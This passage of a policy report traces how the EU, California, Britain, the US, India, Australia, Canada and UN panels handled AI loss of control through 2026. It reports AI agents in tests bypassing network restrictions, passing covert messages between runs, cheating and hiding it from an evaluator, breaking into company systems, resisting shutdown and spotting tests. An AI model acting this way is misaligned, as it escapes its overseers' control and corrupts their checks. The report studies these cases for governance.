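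The Act may not apply to the model, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before they reach the market. Yet Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that arise from "development". The two can be reconciled if a company must examine the development risks of a model it later sells but has no duties for a model it never releases. The dispute matters because the incidents of 2026 also happened during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the EU's powers extend.

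California's law has no such gap, since its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's development and internal use. The escape meets the fourth definition of a critical safety incident if it demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, which the developer has to judge first. Small changes to the example lead to different results:

| What the model does | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
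| Deceives its developer during an ordinary task | Near miss, no separate report | Report within 15 days if catastrophic risk is materially higher |
| Does the same in a test designed to provoke deception | Near miss, no separate report | No report |
| Leaves the test environment without deceiving anyone | Near miss, no separate report | No report |
| Copies its own weights out of secure storage without deceiving anyone | Report within five days | No report |

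The five-day duty in the last row is open to challenge. The drafters counted self-copying as a serious cybersecurity breach, but they also wrote that the Act's definitions prevail, and the Act requires actual harm. Neither regime clearly covers the third row, the plainest case of a system evading control.

### Objections from industry and from safety advocates

Meta argued that the code would hold back innovation and that Europe had taken the wrong course on AI, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The company also thought parts of the code went beyond the Act. The code does add detail, since Article 55 does not mention tiers or safety margins, but Meta remained free to meet the Article 55 duties in its own way.

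Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US government had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. "Forcing" is too strong, though the Commission did promise signatories less paperwork and more predictable enforcement. xAI criticized the code but accepted only its safety chapter, which suggests that it found the rules on copyright and transparency harder to accept than those on loss of control.

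In California, companies had objected that SB 1047 would make them liable for what others did with their models and would discourage the release of open models. SB 53 largely avoids these objections because it mainly requires disclosure. Companies still worried about following different rules in every state. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents the case for acting anyway, which is that federal debate had stalled and that structured transparency could provide evidence for later regulation without halting development.

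Safety advocates think disclosure is not enough. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* calls SB 53 a "weaker sequel" to the vetoed bill. SB 53 does not require a developer to prove that it can shut its model down, and it caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $10 billion in annual sales would be $300 million. SB 53 does make a large developer's published framework enforceable, since the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer breaks it. But the developer may change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

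The EU can impose its higher fines only if its officials can find violations. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Outside evaluators and company reports reduce the office's work, but its staff still need to judge whether a company has set its risk tiers too high. Hamish Hobbs of CLTR, the British think tank, told Soares that the incidents of 2026 had shown that current safeguards were "entirely inadequate". That verdict may be premature for the EU's rules, because the companies built and tested the models involved before the Commission had enforcement powers.

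## National strategies of 2025 and 2026: what remained of loss of control

While experts in Brussels and California were drafting obligations for AI developers, most national governments were turning to growth, adoption and security. Britain, the United States, India, Australia and Canada all reworked their AI policies in 2025, but none passed a national law that year requiring developers to assess loss of control. Most of these countries still addressed the subject, usually through a research programme or a type of test.

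### Britain's plan for growth

Within days of winning the 2024 election, the Labour government asked the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford how Britain could gain more from AI. Clifford knew the debate about loss of control because he had helped prepare the Bletchley summit as Rishi Sunak's representative. His independent report, published as DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), makes 50 recommendations but does not mention loss of control.

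The omission is odd because Clifford expected to see systems "very soon" that could take an objective, then plan and act to achieve it. If progress continued at the same rate, he wrote, AI would be a dominant factor in national security by 2029. But he worried about a state's control over the technology, the third of the four meanings set out at the start. He wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with a say in how advanced systems operate and what values they reflect, and he proposed a Sovereign AI unit to back British companies.

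Clifford still supported safety research, and in recommendation 23 he asked the government to "continue to support and grow" the AI Safety Institute. His reasons were mostly practical. The institute gave Britain international influence, and it needed steady investment to attract good researchers. He also wanted the government to explain quickly how it would regulate frontier models, as long as the regulation did not damage the institute's relations with AI companies.

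In DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025), ministers accepted the recommendation and went further, promising to consult on legislation to protect people from the "critical risks" of the next generation of the most powerful models. They also intended to make the institute a statutory body, with a legal basis that a later minister could not remove alone. They planned to take these steps in spring 2025, but the government had not published the consultation by the end of the year.

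### From "safety" to "security"

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Its original mission, according to the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Kyle's department explained the new name in three texts within ten days, and these differ a good deal in how they treat loss of control.

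| Text | Audience | What it contains on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Press release, 14 February | Journalists and the public | Nothing; the examples are weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse |
| Speech, 14 February | Munich Security Conference | Losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" |
| Letter, 24 February | Chair of the Commons science committee | Risks may come "from the models themselves" |

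*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* suggests that the institute was still concerned with loss of control, although a reader of the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, could easily conclude that it had abandoned the subject. Kyle said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control", and that losing control of AGI in particular had to be avoided at all costs. This was stronger language than the 2021 strategy had used.

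Ministers did narrow the institute's remit in other areas, announcing that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle (2025) explained in his letter to the committee that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. Under its new name, the institute therefore moved further from the harms that civil society groups had wanted Sunak to put first in 2023, and was left to work on the most severe risks.

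The AI Security Institute's later work is better evidence than any of the three texts. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists alignment, control and autonomy as research areas. The work on autonomy covers much the same abilities the institute had planned to test for in 2024. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million and up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

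In that announcement, the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, raised the old concern, warning that misaligned systems "could act in ways beyond our ability to control". The government added the new justification that lack of trust was one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, and that solving alignment would remove it. An official who cared only about growth could support the fund for that reason alone.

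The institute's budget is less encouraging. DSIT (2025) allocates it £66 million for 2025–26 and then £60 million a year until 2029–30, to "maintain current operations". The government had agreed to "grow" the institute, but this is a 9% cut followed by a flat budget whose value inflation will erode. The department's total research budget rises in real terms over the same years. The Sovereign AI unit could receive up to £500 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, about twice the institute's £240 million for the four years from 2026.

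### Control research in the American plan

President Trump's administration had fewer reasons to keep loss of control on its agenda. It revoked the previous administration's main order on AI in January 2025 and renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. In July, the White House published its strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), with "Winning the Race" on the title page. But one of the plan's 30 items is called "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs".

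The argument in that item starts from ignorance. Engineers know in general how large language models work but often cannot explain a particular output, so they have trouble predicting what a system will do. This makes advanced AI hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake. Research would remove the obstacle. The White House attached three actions:

- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) would lead a programme on interpretability, "AI control systems" and resistance to attack, together with CAISI and the National Science Foundation.
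- The next national plan for AI research would give these subjects priority.
- Several departments would organise a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for weaknesses, including in "use control".

None of the three has a funding amount or a deadline. The item also does not specify what people might lose control of, or how. Its reasoning resembles the NSCAI's 2021 case for testing. In AI safety research, "control" often means methods for keeping a system in check even if it is misaligned. DARPA could fund such methods under this heading, but it could equally fund work on making drones respond more predictably to commands.

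Commentators read the item in opposite ways. *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treated it as central to the plan and described it as a call for major investment. That overstates the case, since the item has no budget. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025), an opinion piece, complained that the plan ignored AGI and superintelligence. The description is fair, but research into why models behave as they do would also be useful for more capable systems, even if the plan doesn't use those terms.

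Other parts of the plan could also have covered loss of control. CAISI was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The plan also mentions possible "backdoors and other malicious behavior", but in an item about AI systems from adversaries. An American model that deceived its American developer fits neither description well. The White House also wanted response teams and government playbooks to prepare for AI failures that disrupt critical services.

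Research on control reaches the step "assigned to a named actor", because the president has authority over DARPA. But loss of control reaches no step, since the plan does not describe it as a danger.

### A listed risk in India

India's text is more explicit. In July 2025 the electronics and information technology ministry, MeitY, appointed a committee under the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran to review Indian law and developments abroad and draft suitable guidelines, according to LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025). MeitY released the resulting *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) that November, so they combine an expert committee's advice with a statement of government policy.

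The committee put loss of control fifth among six categories of risk and wrote that it "could disrupt public order and safety". Elsewhere it described how advanced systems might create covert protocols and work together in ways that cause a "disruptive loss of control". This brief description gives a mechanism for loss of control, which none of the French, German or Dutch reports of 2018 to 2021 had done.

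A separate passage, "Mitigating Loss of Control", recommends that people be able to review and override AI outputs at critical points. The committee recognised that this fails when a system acts faster than anyone can follow, as in high-speed algorithmic trading. For such systems it suggested circuit breakers, automated checks and built-in limits. It also said that critical sectors should monitor and test their systems and keep audit trails. India's central bank may have influenced the choice of trading as an example, since its own committee on AI in finance had supplied the guidelines' seven principles.

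Most of these remedies concern a person's power over a single decision or a machine that fails at high speed. They would do less against the covert cooperation the committee itself described, and the circuit breakers have the same weakness as China's.

The formal recommendation is to "require human oversight and other safeguards" against loss of control, especially in critical infrastructure, but it does not specify who should impose them. The committee thought India needed no separate AI law for the time being and preferred voluntary measures, some of which regulators might make mandatory later. One of its principles is "Innovation over Restraint". A power grid regulator could use its existing authority to demand a means of shutting down an AI system, but it is not required to. The safeguards are therefore only recommended, and they have no budget of their own.

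Summaries of the guidelines also leave out loss of control. The ten-point overview at the start gives examples of AI risks that cover the other five categories in some form. A month later, the government's Press Information Bureau (2025) gave bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency as examples of AI risks. Officials who read only these short versions would not learn that the committee had raised loss of control.

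### Australia abandons a legal duty

In February 2024 the Australian government appointed a temporary group of 12 experts to advise it on rules for AI in high-risk settings. That September the government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails". One would have required organisations to make human control or intervention possible, and another would have required them to test AI models and monitor them in use. The government also suggested applying the guardrails to advanced general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can fully foresee and which include some of the systems most relevant to loss of control.

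The National AI Plan of December 2025 does not include the mandatory guardrails. The government chose to rely on existing laws and regulators, much as the Productivity Commission, its permanent economic adviser, had urged in August when it recommended pausing the proposal. Voluntary guidance for businesses, published in October, still includes human control as one of six practices.

A week before the plan appeared, however, ministers announced an Australian AI Safety Institute with A$29.9 million to monitor and test advanced AI and share its findings. The government took on part of the testing proposed in 2024, but it did not impose the proposed legal duty on companies to keep their systems under human control.

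Canada followed a similar course. Its proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament. Evan Solomon, who became the country's first AI minister that May, put more weight on economic benefits than on regulation. In September he appointed a task force of more than 25 people and gave them 30 days to collect ideas for a new national strategy. The task force's themes included safe AI and public trust, and one member ran LawZero, an organisation Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI. Members submitted their own recommendations instead of negotiating a joint text, which avoids vague compromises but lets a minister pick the advice he prefers. Solomon promised the strategy by the end of 2025, then postponed it to 2026.

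Canada had already begun work on control. The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and it joined Britain's Alignment Project before the task force existed.

### Research, tests and incident records

| Country | Wording on control | Action | Body responsible | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Absent from the plan; "catastrophic" in Kyle's speech | Tests and alignment research | AI Security Institute | £240 million over four years for all its work |
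| United States | Frontier systems are "poorly understood" | Research on interpretability, control and robustness | DARPA, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation | No sum |
| India | Loss of control is one of six risks | Human oversight, circuit breakers, an incident database | None named for oversight | No sum |
| Australia | Human control, in voluntary guidance | Tests and monitoring of advanced AI | AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million |

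Governments mostly kept measures they could carry out with their own staff and money, and dropped or delayed those that would have bound companies. Britain postponed its legislation, Australia abandoned its guardrails, and the United States revoked an order that had required developers to report the results of safety tests on their largest models. The cost to companies explains this better than doubts about the evidence do, since the American reports would have supplied some evidence. The White House wrote of "onerous regulation", and the Indian committee wanted to avoid "compliance-heavy" rules.

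Whether an organisation already existed to do the work seems to have mattered more than the wording of a plan. Clifford did not mention loss of control, yet research on it continued because the institute already employed people who did that work. The Indian committee named the risk and gave it a section, but did not make anyone responsible for its main remedy. Australia is harder to explain this way, because the government dropped the proposal to make human control a legal requirement but still endorsed it in guidance. Funding went to the part of the work that a public laboratory could carry out.

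Each of the new forms also changes what people look for. Research can show how to control a system without obliging anyone to use the method. Security tests tend to assume an attacker, so testing whether a model helps a novice make a weapon shows what a malicious user could do with it, but not whether the model would hide its abilities from the tester. An institute can run both kinds of test, as Britain's does, but a minister who thinks of security as protection from criminals and hostile states may see less need for tests of concealment.

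Incident monitoring can miss a loss of control that causes no harm. The Indian committee proposed a national database to which organisations could report without fear of penalties, and hoped that regulators would learn from the patterns. But it cited the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which requires that a system's development, use or malfunction lead to actual harm. The harmless escape used earlier to compare EU and Californian law would not qualify. The database would fill with reports of deepfakes and wrongful refusals, and an official who consulted it might conclude that loss of control had never happened in India.

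## International scientific panels, 2023–2026: findings without recommendations

Two international expert groups set up by governments have examined loss of control in more depth than most national commissions. One, led by Yoshua Bengio, writes the *International AI Safety Report*. The other is the UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs. Under their mandates, both groups can describe the danger but cannot recommend how governments should respond.

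### Why governments wanted evidence without advice

A national commission advises one government and can usually take that government's aims as given. An international panel reports to dozens of governments, some of which want binding rules for AI while others oppose them, so almost any recommendation would favour one side. The usual model for such a panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research since 1988 and leaves policy choices to governments.

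The United Nations preliminary report notes that most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Secretary-General António Guterres, quoted by Euronews (2026), said the UN panel would let countries engage "on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity.

Both groups write of an "evidence dilemma" but describe it differently. Bengio's team warned that waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed, but also that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. A minister who distrusts regulation could quote the second warning but not the UN panel's account, which stressed that by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to act on it.

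### Three versions of the International AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned the report at the Bletchley summit and hosted its secretariat. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN each had an adviser on the interim version of May 2024. The advisers included academics and officials. The American adviser worked at the Commerce Department, and the Dutch one came from the WRR, the council that had treated fear of superintelligence as a matter for "demystification". China's adviser was Zeng Yi, a member of the country's AI governance committee. The advisers helped set the scope and commented on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decided what to print, so no government had a veto.

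The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) described loss of control as future scenarios in which society can no longer "meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents, even if those agents are clearly causing harm. Much of the evidence was mathematical. In models of idealised agents with advanced planning abilities, many agents resist interference, accumulate resources and avoid being switched off, because these actions help with almost any goal. For example, an agent that has to sort a million files will sort fewer if someone turns it off halfway. But most of these proofs assume a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers have considerable influence over the goals a model learns.

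The few observations of real systems were mixed. Chatbots shifted their stated views towards those of the user, whether or not those views were true, because this earned better feedback. In some case studies, systems had learned to mislead others without being instructed to. But some newer models were easier to control because training methods had improved. The report described broad agreement among experts that existing systems posed no significant risk of loss of control.

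Experts disagreed about whether humans could lose control of future AI systems. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others considered it improbable but severe enough to deserve attention. The panel did not average these views or choose among them. It said that there was no accepted method for estimating the likelihood, and that expert opinion could not replace the missing research. It also distinguished irreversible outcomes from catastrophic ones, noting that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. A page at the end of the report recorded "differing views".

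The first full edition, in January 2025, used the stricter definition quoted earlier. It also distinguished people gradually giving up oversight from systems actively undermining it, much as British officials had done in 2023. It reported modest progress towards the relevant abilities, such as programming and finding ways around oversight. Expert opinion was still divided.

By February 2026, more of the evidence came from testing. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Models also distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in tests more often than before, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

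The second edition also has experimental evidence on human oversight. In a trial with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Villani had argued in 2018 that judges' incentives would lead them to defer to a risk score, and Bengio and colleagues cite measurements of similar behaviour.

The writers narrowed the report to risks at the frontier of AI, leaving out subjects such as bias and copyright, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. Chapters end with evidence gaps and "challenges for policymakers", which lets the writers describe a trade-off without saying how to settle it. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed drafts, but the writers were free to reject their comments.

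### From a UN advisory body to a panel of 40

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Guterres appointed in October 2023, was closer to an expert commission because it could recommend policy. Its final report of September 2024 called first for a scientific panel modelled on the IPCC, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). Member states promised one that month in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology. The General Assembly created the panel by a resolution of 26 August 2025, less than a year after the advisory body proposed it, and the proposal didn't oblige any state to restrict AI.

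Governments had to decide how much say they would have over a panel's reports. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed that a council of 40 member states approve the annual report. A two-thirds majority could change the wording, and any state could add a dissenting footnote. The three expected states to pay more attention to a report that they had approved. They also wanted to keep people with current ties to industry or government off the main expert committee.

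The General Assembly appoints the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, who serve in a personal capacity, but neither states nor the UN approve the findings. The panel can therefore publish quickly, but without the political commitment that Morse and colleagues hoped approval would bring. Its mandate excludes military AI, so it does not cover the escalation risks that had concerned the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI).

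*UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026) reports that the 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries. Several had already advised governments: Mark Coeckelbergh sat on the EU's expert group, Joëlle Barral on France's commission, and Balaraman Ravindran led the committee that drafted India's guidelines. The General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against.

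In its preliminary report that July, the panel wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions, and that cases of violations were accumulating. In laboratory tests, systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety depends largely on the developers' goodwill.

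The panel sometimes came close to giving advice. It wrote that national and regional AI safety institutes "may help" to build capacity, and that global access to AI in more languages requires investment. Guterres was more direct at the launch, where he said, "My message to governments is simple: do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The United Nations announced that the panel plans its first comprehensive report for 2027.

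### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the agents bypassed network restrictions and communicated between test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into some OpenAI and Hugging Face systems, all without step-by-step human guidance.

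Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agents had spent weeks exploiting OpenAI's own test systems before they reached Hugging Face. They left messages for later agents in an internal tool, which became a makeshift message board. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR, an independent evaluation group, found that about 700 of them joined the attack, and that their main aim was apparently to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

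The agents did not copy themselves elsewhere. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents' weights kept running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could still switch them off. The incident looks like a deviation in the terms that Stix and colleagues proposed, since people contained it and no published estimate of the damage comes near their $1.4 billion threshold.

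### What the UN panel concluded

The panel published an unedited version of its brief on the incident on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York. The panel starts from the premise that loss of control can arise when three conditions coincide: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The agents sought information about how they were scored, which OpenAI did not intend. They could break into computer systems, and they worked in an environment whose restrictions they could get around.

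The panel described two effects of training to explain where the goal came from. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, as the boat-racing program did when it circled for points. Reward tampering means interfering with the scoring itself, as the program would have done if it had changed its recorded score. Training can encourage both because it rewards the score, which is a stand-in for what the developers want.

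The panel's definition of loss of control is less strict than those in the safety report, and the choice of definition decides whether the summer's events count:

| Definition | Does the incident fit? |
|---|---|
| Interim safety report, 2024: society can no longer meaningfully constrain AI agents, even if they are clearly causing harm | No, because people stopped the agents |
| First full edition, 2025: AI operates outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | No, for the same reason |
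| UN panel, 2026: humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop the system | Arguably yes, until people discovered and halted the activity |

In its press release, published by the United Nations, the panel called neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation" of the incident. It also raised the more serious concern that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and hide what they do. Safeguards designed today might then fail once agents can understand and plan around them. The panel concluded that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

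The incident does not fully support that last conclusion. If OpenAI had neglected basic precautions, its experience is weak evidence of how well thorough ones would have worked. The evidence for the concern about training is better, because a weak network restriction explains how the agents got out but not why they concealed their cheating.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote that AI safety researchers had largely treated such incidents as a crisis of alignment, and they looked for a middle ground between those researchers and cybersecurity specialists. They had argued earlier that organisations can control AI through familiar means, such as monitoring and limited access, without first perfecting its goals. Both contributed to the 2026 safety report, so the experts whom governments consult disagree among themselves. An important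 question in this dispute is whether agents will become able to defeat good safeguards, which an attack on poor ones cannot settle.

The panel did not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It also refused to treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. The caution is justified, because the number of agents that misbehaved does not give a probability without the number that ran under similar conditions and did not misbehave. The 1,200 agents also exchanged messages, so they were not independent trials. The panel could still have published a range of expert forecasts with suitable warnings. Bengio and colleagues had used forecasts and scenarios from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute for the second safety report to make uncertain futures more concrete.

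The evidence behind the brief is also limited. The panel drew on disclosures by the two companies and on METR's investigation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* noted beforehand that METR's review would be short and cover specific questions, not every root cause. The sequence of events is therefore better established than the reasons the agents developed such goals.

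### Options from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity

The panel made no recommendations, but it reviewed how other dangerous industries manage risk. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses as well as crashes, and some systems protect pilots who report their own mistakes. A similar system for AI could record the harmless escapes that EU and Californian law mostly leave out of incident reports. One reason to share such records across borders, according to the panel, is that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern.

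Nuclear plants use several layers of protection so that one failure does not lead to disaster. Suppose an AI developer has three safeguards, each of which fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. The comparison with nuclear plants is limited because an AI agent, unlike a reactor, may study its own safeguards. An agent that understands the first safeguard may also know how to defeat the other two, and in the worst case all three then fail together once in 100 attempts. Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel, said that existing practices "may not be enough" for more capable agents and that both the AI and the system around it need protection.

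The panel did not say which option should come first, who should pay for it or which company should adopt it. Loss of control therefore stays at "assessed" on the five-step scale, however serious the findings are. A ministry that wants to act on the brief must first commission other advice or write its own proposal.

### Did neutrality win acceptance?

Leaving out recommendations helped the scientists agree. The panel's members, who include scientists from the United States, China and Russia, broadly agreed that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking. Diplomats from those countries would probably have found that statement harder to negotiate. But the members speak only for themselves, so their governments have not accepted the finding.

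The American government did not stay involved, even though the panels avoided making recommendations. The United States had an adviser on the interim safety report but is not listed among the 29 countries that nominated advisers for the second edition. It then voted against the UN panel's membership, and its diplomats called the panel an overreach by the UN. Avoiding recommendations could not answer that objection, which was about who should assess AI. Most of the leading developers are based in the United States.

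Others have questioned whether the panel is neutral. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties matter because the panel's influence depends on trust. They do not show which way any bias would run, since the companies' early backers include philanthropists who also fund research on catastrophic AI risk.

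The IPCC's findings go to annual climate conferences, where governments negotiate commitments. The UN's AI panel reports to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a discussion forum that next meets in New York in May 2027, eight months after the brief. Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the safety report, has called for stronger political will to act on the report's findings, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*. On the day of the UN panel's preliminary report, political and technology leaders announced a separate AI for Good Global Commission, as Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. Its co-chairs are Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce.

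A panel can be more useful to governments, without prescribing policy, by comparing their options. The IPCC compares the costs and effects of ways to cut emissions and leaves the choice to governments. The UN's AI panel could do the same for shutdown tests or incident reporting, but first it needs evidence on how well they work. Its members found that existing governance measures rarely include any check on whether they work in practice.

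### Where national bodies used the findings

The clearest case is California, whose working group drew on the safety report's first edition in June 2025 and adopted its classification of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The international experts thus supplied evidence, and a way of organising it, to a group that could make recommendations, and legislators put several of those recommendations into SB 53.

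Scientists who met in Singapore in April 2025, with the government's support, built on the safety report to draw up the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a section on assessing the risk of loss of control. This moves loss of control to "recommended", though the recommendation is for more research and does not bind developers.

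India's link to the safety report is Ravindran, who advised on the interim version in 2024, the year before his committee put loss of control on India's official list of AI risks. He may have taken the idea from that work, although by then it was widely available elsewhere. Bengio likewise helped to write the EU's code of practice while chairing the safety report. Because the same few people work for more than one of these bodies, a government that finds the same warning in several of their documents has less independent confirmation than the number of documents suggests.

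## Britain and the United States after the summer 2026 incident

The UN panel could explain how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, but its mandate did not allow it to advise governments on what to do next. In Britain, parliamentary committees considered that question and mostly proposed laws. In the United States, President Trump assigned it to a task force of officials that could not make rules itself. By early December, neither country had passed a national law requiring developers to keep their AI systems under control.

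### Two British committees in September

On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what the break-in meant for Britain's safety framework, which reporting rules applied to such incidents, and whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. The rest of the letter concerned Matt Clifford, who had written the AI Opportunities Action Plan. He had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest.

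Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and members of the House of Lords, also called for an AI law, though for different reasons. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concentrates on equality, privacy and the right to a remedy. Its examples include sexualised deepfakes, software that profiles prisoners, and facial recognition in public places. The committee complained that developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, though those organisations are often less able to prevent harm.

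The committee made 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for developers and a ban on AI that infers people's emotions, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). It also wanted a new oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The French, German and Dutch reports of 2018 to 2021 raised much the same concerns. A due diligence duty might also lead a developer to guard against escapes, but the committee argued for it mainly on grounds of discrimination and redress. The government's reply was due by 14 November and had not appeared by 17 November.

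In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

### The business committee's ten gaps

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee dealt with escaping AI agents more directly. It opened its inquiry on 13 October by questioning former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. According to the committee's announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The same announcement says that the AI Security Institute and senior officials gave evidence last. The 11 members,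 seven of them from the governing Labour Party, finished a first report within four weeks and published it on 18 November.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) starts from the institute's dependence on companies' consent. No one is required to tell the institute about an incident, or to act if the institute judges a model dangerous and the company disagrees. The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework and made recommendations on each. The right-hand column below illustrates each gap, in our words rather than the committee's, with the case of an AI agent that escapes during a company's internal tests.

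| Gap | What filling it could change after such an escape |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | The state, rather than the developer, would decide how much risk of escape is tolerable |
| Statutory powers of access to models | The institute could examine the model without the company's consent |
| Independent verification of safety claims | An outsider would check whether the test environment is really sealed |
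| Controls on training, internal use and containment | The company would have a legal duty to contain the agent before release |
| Safety evidence before release | Nothing at first, but the company would have to explain the escape before it could sell the model |
| Mandatory incident reporting | The government would learn of the escape from the company |
| Powers to restrict or halt deployment | Officials could keep the model off the British market |
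| Safeguards for irreversible release | Nothing, unless the company planned to publish the model's weights |
| Liability and redress | The organisation that the agent broke into could more easily claim compensation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees who had seen warning signs could report them with less fear of dismissal |

Four of these gaps matter most for loss of control. Statutory access would replace the voluntary arrangement that worried the Commons science committee in 2024. Mandatory reporting would resolve the question Onwurah put to the minister. The power to halt deployment would let the institute, or at least the government, prevail in disputes with a company. Controls on internal use and containment would apply earliest, while a model is still in the laboratory, where the July incident began.

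That last gap is also the hardest for Britain to fill. As the committee noted, companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament can stop a company from selling a model in Britain, but it has much less influence over how engineers in San Francisco seal off a test environment. Google DeepMind, based in London, is a partial exception. A British power to halt deployment would still give foreign companies some reason to take care, since they would risk losing the British market.

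### Loss of control, misuse and trust

The committee's first argument for action was economic growth. It cited OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth, and argued that Britain would not get this benefit if people distrusted the technology. In its summary, the committee described agents escaping from tests and getting into government systems as events that "damaged that trust".

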